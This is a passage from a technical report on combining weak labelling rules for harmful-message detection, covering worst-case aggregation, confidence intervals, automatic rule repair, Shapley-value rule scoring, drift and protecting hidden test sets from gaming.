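minimise over classifiers [maximise over permitted labels (error rate)]

If every limit is correct, the true labels are among the permitted ones, so the classifier's error on the training examples can't exceed the worst-case error. If a limit is too low, the true labels may fall outside the permitted set, and the guarantee no longer holds.

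Copied rules do little damage under this approach because an exact copy only repeats a limit that already applies. Arachie and Huang combined one good rule with a growing number of copies of a bad one. Their classifier's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while a classifier trained on the rules' average grew steadily less accurate.

The researchers also compared the methods on 11 tasks, where each rule was a simple classifier that used only one feature. The table shows accuracy on three of the tasks, with three rules each. One version used the rules' measured error rates as the limits, and the other used a guessed limit of 30% for every rule.

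| Task | Best single rule | Trained on the rules' average | Worst case, measured limits | Worst case, guessed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 84.6% | 84.6% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| Soil type from satellite images | 88.0% | 91.6% | 93.6% | 98.2% |
| Fetal heart readings | 94.6% | 94.2% | 80.3% | 65.7% |

On the fetal heart readings, the worst-case method did much worse than the best rule alone, even with measured limits. The method allows for labels that may never occur, which probably made it too cautious about a very good rule. The guessed limits were also wrong for this task, because the other two rules erred about 40% of the time. The measured limits came from the true labels of the whole training set, which a real project wouldn't have.

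#### What more gold labels can achieve

An and Dasgupta use the same idea to merge votes into probabilities, and add limits on how common each class is. They prove that their method is consistent, meaning that as the estimates of the rules' accuracies and the class frequencies become exact, the merged probabilities approach the best that any weighted vote of this form can achieve. The gap is at most 2ε‖θ‖₁, where ε is the largest margin of error in the estimates and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the ideal weights. Their earlier counterexample shows that EM lacks this guarantee.

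A consistent method can still be inaccurate, because even the best weighted vote may be poor. An and Dasgupta tested their method on ten datasets, with 100 gold labels for each. The last column of the table below shows the lowest log loss that any weighted vote of this form could achieve. Answering "50%" for every example gives a log loss of 0.69.

| Task | Error, majority vote | Error, worst case | Log loss, majority vote | Log loss, worst case | Lowest possible log loss |
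|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 31.9% | 13.5% | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Spam in YouTube comments | 18.8% | 24.3% | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Cancer diagnosis | 52.1% | 40.5% | 14.87 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

On cancer diagnosis, the worst-case method avoided majority vote's confident mistakes, but mainly by predicting probabilities close to 50% for every case. The labelling rules were so weak that even weighting them ideally would have helped little.

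The method had the lowest or joint lowest log loss on eight of the ten datasets. Its error rate was lower than majority vote's on six, higher on three and the same on one. It had some advantage over the other label models, since most of them used no gold labels.

### Confidence intervals for groups of messages

Álvarez and colleagues use similar limits to calculate how far the merged probabilities could be wrong. Their uncertainty set contains every way of assigning label probabilities to the examples that satisfies

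|average of Φ(votes, label) − τ̂| ≤ λ

Here Φ is a list of measurements for each example, such as whether a particular rule is wrong about it. The estimated average of each measurement is τ̂, and λ is the margin of error. The rules' error rates are estimated from gold labels, but how often two rules disagree can be calculated from their votes alone.

An engineer can then choose any group of messages, such as those with a merged probability of harm above 90%. The method finds the lowest and highest shares of harmful messages that the uncertainty set allows for that group. If these are 50% and 70%, the merged probabilities for that group are too high.

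If there is at least a 95% chance that all the margins of error are wide enough, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true share. This guarantee covers all groups at once, so it still holds if engineers look at one interval and then choose a smaller group to investigate. It doesn't require the rules to be independent or better than chance. But if the gold labels come from a biased sample, such as messages that matched a rule, the margins could be too narrow and the intervals wrong.

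#### How wide the intervals become

A weak rule gives a wide interval for the share of flagged messages that are harmful. If a rule flags 20% of messages and is wrong on at most 5% of all messages, at least 75% of the flagged messages must be harmful. If it could be wrong on 20% of all messages, every flagged message could be safe, so the interval runs from 0% to 100%. The interval is also wide when the rule flags few messages. If the rule flagged only 10% of messages and could be wrong on 5% of all messages, the interval would run from 50% to 100%. Other rules can narrow these intervals, but only if they add information.

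Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are loose when groups are small or rules are few. They tested the method on eight datasets, using 100 random gold labels to estimate the rules' errors. The intervals contained the true share in all their experiments, even with margins of one standard error, which are narrower than the theory requires for 95% confidence.

The method also produces merged probabilities, which had the lowest or joint lowest log loss on all eight datasets. However, no method's probabilities were very reliable on spam in text messages, the task closest to harm detection. This method's calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual proportions, was 0.30, and the other methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42.

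For rare harm, the intervals can be too wide to use. The detector that flagged 10,890 of a million messages is wrong on about 1% of all messages. If gold labels showed only that its error rate was at most 1.1%, it could be wrong on as many as 11,000 messages. That is more than it flagged, so the flagged messages could all be safe or all be harmful.

Adding the base rate helps a lot. If the error rate is between 0.9% and 1.1% and the base rate is between 0.08% and 0.12%, then between 3% and 11% of the flagged messages are harmful. But estimating the base rate that precisely from a random sample takes nearly 100,000 labels. Worst-case methods still require finding rare examples, even though they avoid the assumption that rules are independent.

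### Finding and repairing bad rules

A small gold set can also show which rules to fix. Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, describe RuleCleaner, a system that edits rules automatically. It treats each rule as a series of yes-or-no tests that lead to a vote. It looks for the fewest changes to the votes on the gold examples that would give each example enough votes and make both the votes and the rules accurate enough. It then adds tests to the rules to produce those changes.

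One rule for product reviews labelled a review "positive" whenever it contained "star" or "stars", so it mislabelled one-star reviews. RuleCleaner changed the rule to label these reviews "negative" if they also contained the word "one". The repair fixes "One star. Rather poorly written" but would also mislabel "One of the best things I've bought, five stars". Li and colleagues limit the number of changes to reduce this risk, but they can't guarantee that a repair will improve labels outside the gold set.

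The measured gains were still large. On fake news, 40 gold labels raised the accuracy of the merged labels from 71% to 92%. When GPT-4-turbo rewrote the same rules, accuracy reached 81%. On Amazon reviews, 20 gold labels raised accuracy from 60% to 77%, compared with 70% for GPT-4-turbo.

The gain also depended on the label model. The table shows average accuracy before and after the repairs.

| Label model | Before repair | After repair |
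|---|---|---|
| MeTaL | 53.8% | 69.3% |
| Dawid and Skene | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| Triplet method | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.5% | 69.0% |

The repairs hardly improved majority vote, and afterwards all four methods had similar accuracy. The repairs may therefore have mostly fixed problems that the more complicated label models had with the original rules.

The small number of gold labels is also slightly misleading, because in their main tests Li and colleagues chose examples so that the original merged labels were right on half of them and wrong on the rest. A real team would have to label more examples to find that mixture. Repairs also make rules harder to read. With 40 gold labels, the average repaired rule for spam in text messages had 25 tests and outcomes, up from 14 with 20 labels.

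When rules are pooled from many teams, the gold labels used to check each rule must follow the same policy as that rule. Otherwise, the system will wrongly change rules that correctly follow a different team's definition of harm.

#### Measuring what each rule contributes

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which rules to remove. Guan and Koudas describe a rule that is right only about half the time but labels examples near the boundary between two classes. Without that rule, the final classifier puts the boundary in the wrong place and makes many more mistakes.

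The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a shared reward, measures each rule's contribution. It averages how much a rule improves the result when it joins the pool, over every order in which the rules could join. Suppose one rule votes correctly on an example and another votes wrongly. With no votes, the correct label has a probability of 50%. The correct rule raises this probability from 50% to 100% if it joins first, and from 0% to 50% if it joins second. Its value is therefore 50 percentage points, and the other rule's value is −50.

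Testing every combination of rules would normally mean retraining the classifier a huge number of times. WeShap avoids this by calculating the rules' values for a simpler pipeline, which merges votes by majority and predicts each gold example's label from the most similar training examples. WeShap can also score individual votes, so a team can discard a rule's votes where they do harm and keep the others.

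Silencing harmful votes raised the end classifier's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points on average across nine datasets, 5.0 points more than the best earlier method. Those tests used Snorkel as the label model, so the values were also useful outside the simpler pipeline. But the gold sets ranged from 120 to 5,561 examples, so some were not small. Silencing also applies only to votes on the training examples, whereas a repaired rule can run on new messages.

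Guan and Koudas suggest using the values to divide credit among contributors. That would be risky without a check for copies, because rules that vote correctly on an example share the credit equally when no rule opposes them. A contributor who submitted nine copies of another team's rule would then get 90% of that credit.

Accuracy is also the wrong goal when harm is rare, because a rule that always votes "safe" would score well. The people running a pool would need to find enough harmful gold examples and then give them more weight. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 120 messages would probably contain no harmful ones.

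### Drift and retesting

Test results go out of date as people change what they write, which researchers call drift. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, held workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. The experts expected generative AI to help attackers outpace existing defences at first, and to strengthen those defences later. Although these are only predictions, they are a reason to test more often.

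Precision can change even when the detector hasn't. If the base rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, precision falls from about 8% to 4% even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. A drop in recall is easier to overlook. When scammers adopt wording the detector doesn't recognise, it flags fewer messages, and the platform may appear to have fewer scams. Only new gold labels from unflagged messages can show whether there are fewer scams or the detector is missing more of them.

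Sudden events can also distort a sample. Kelley and colleagues write that in 2023 the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received a million reports in one day for the first time, because of a single viral meme. A test sample from such a day could mainly measure whether the detector recognises one image. Teams can reduce this problem by spreading their samples over several weeks and counting near-identical items once.

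The whole detector also needs to be tested again after every rule change, because editing one rule can change the label model's weights for the others.

Reviewers can compare two versions of a detector with little labelling by running both on the same traffic and labelling only the messages on which they differ. If the versions disagree on 600 of a million messages, reviewers can read all 600 and count exactly how many correct detections and false alarms the new version adds or removes. They would still need the random and stratified samples to find harm that both versions miss.

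### Test sets that contributors can't see

A shared test set lets the people running a pool compare detectors fairly, but it loses its value if contributors can read it. A rule author who sees a missed message can add its exact wording to a rule, which improves the score without catching any similar messages. For the same reason, the people running the pool should keep the examples they use to repair rules or choose settings separate from the final test set. Keeping test items secret also helps expose sabotage.

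Even if the test messages are hidden, contributors who can submit rules as often as they like could learn which phrases appear in them by adding one phrase at a time and watching for a change in the score. The pool's operators can limit the number of submissions, publish rounded scores and regularly replace some of the messages. They should also run the rules without internet access, because a rule that calls its author's own model could send the author every test message.

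Organisations that can't share messages could test the detector locally and report only the counts, much as SpamAssassin's volunteers test rules on their own email. They would need to report the counts separately for each policy and explain how they chose the messages. Otherwise, a detector could get a high combined score because most of the test messages had matched one of its rules.
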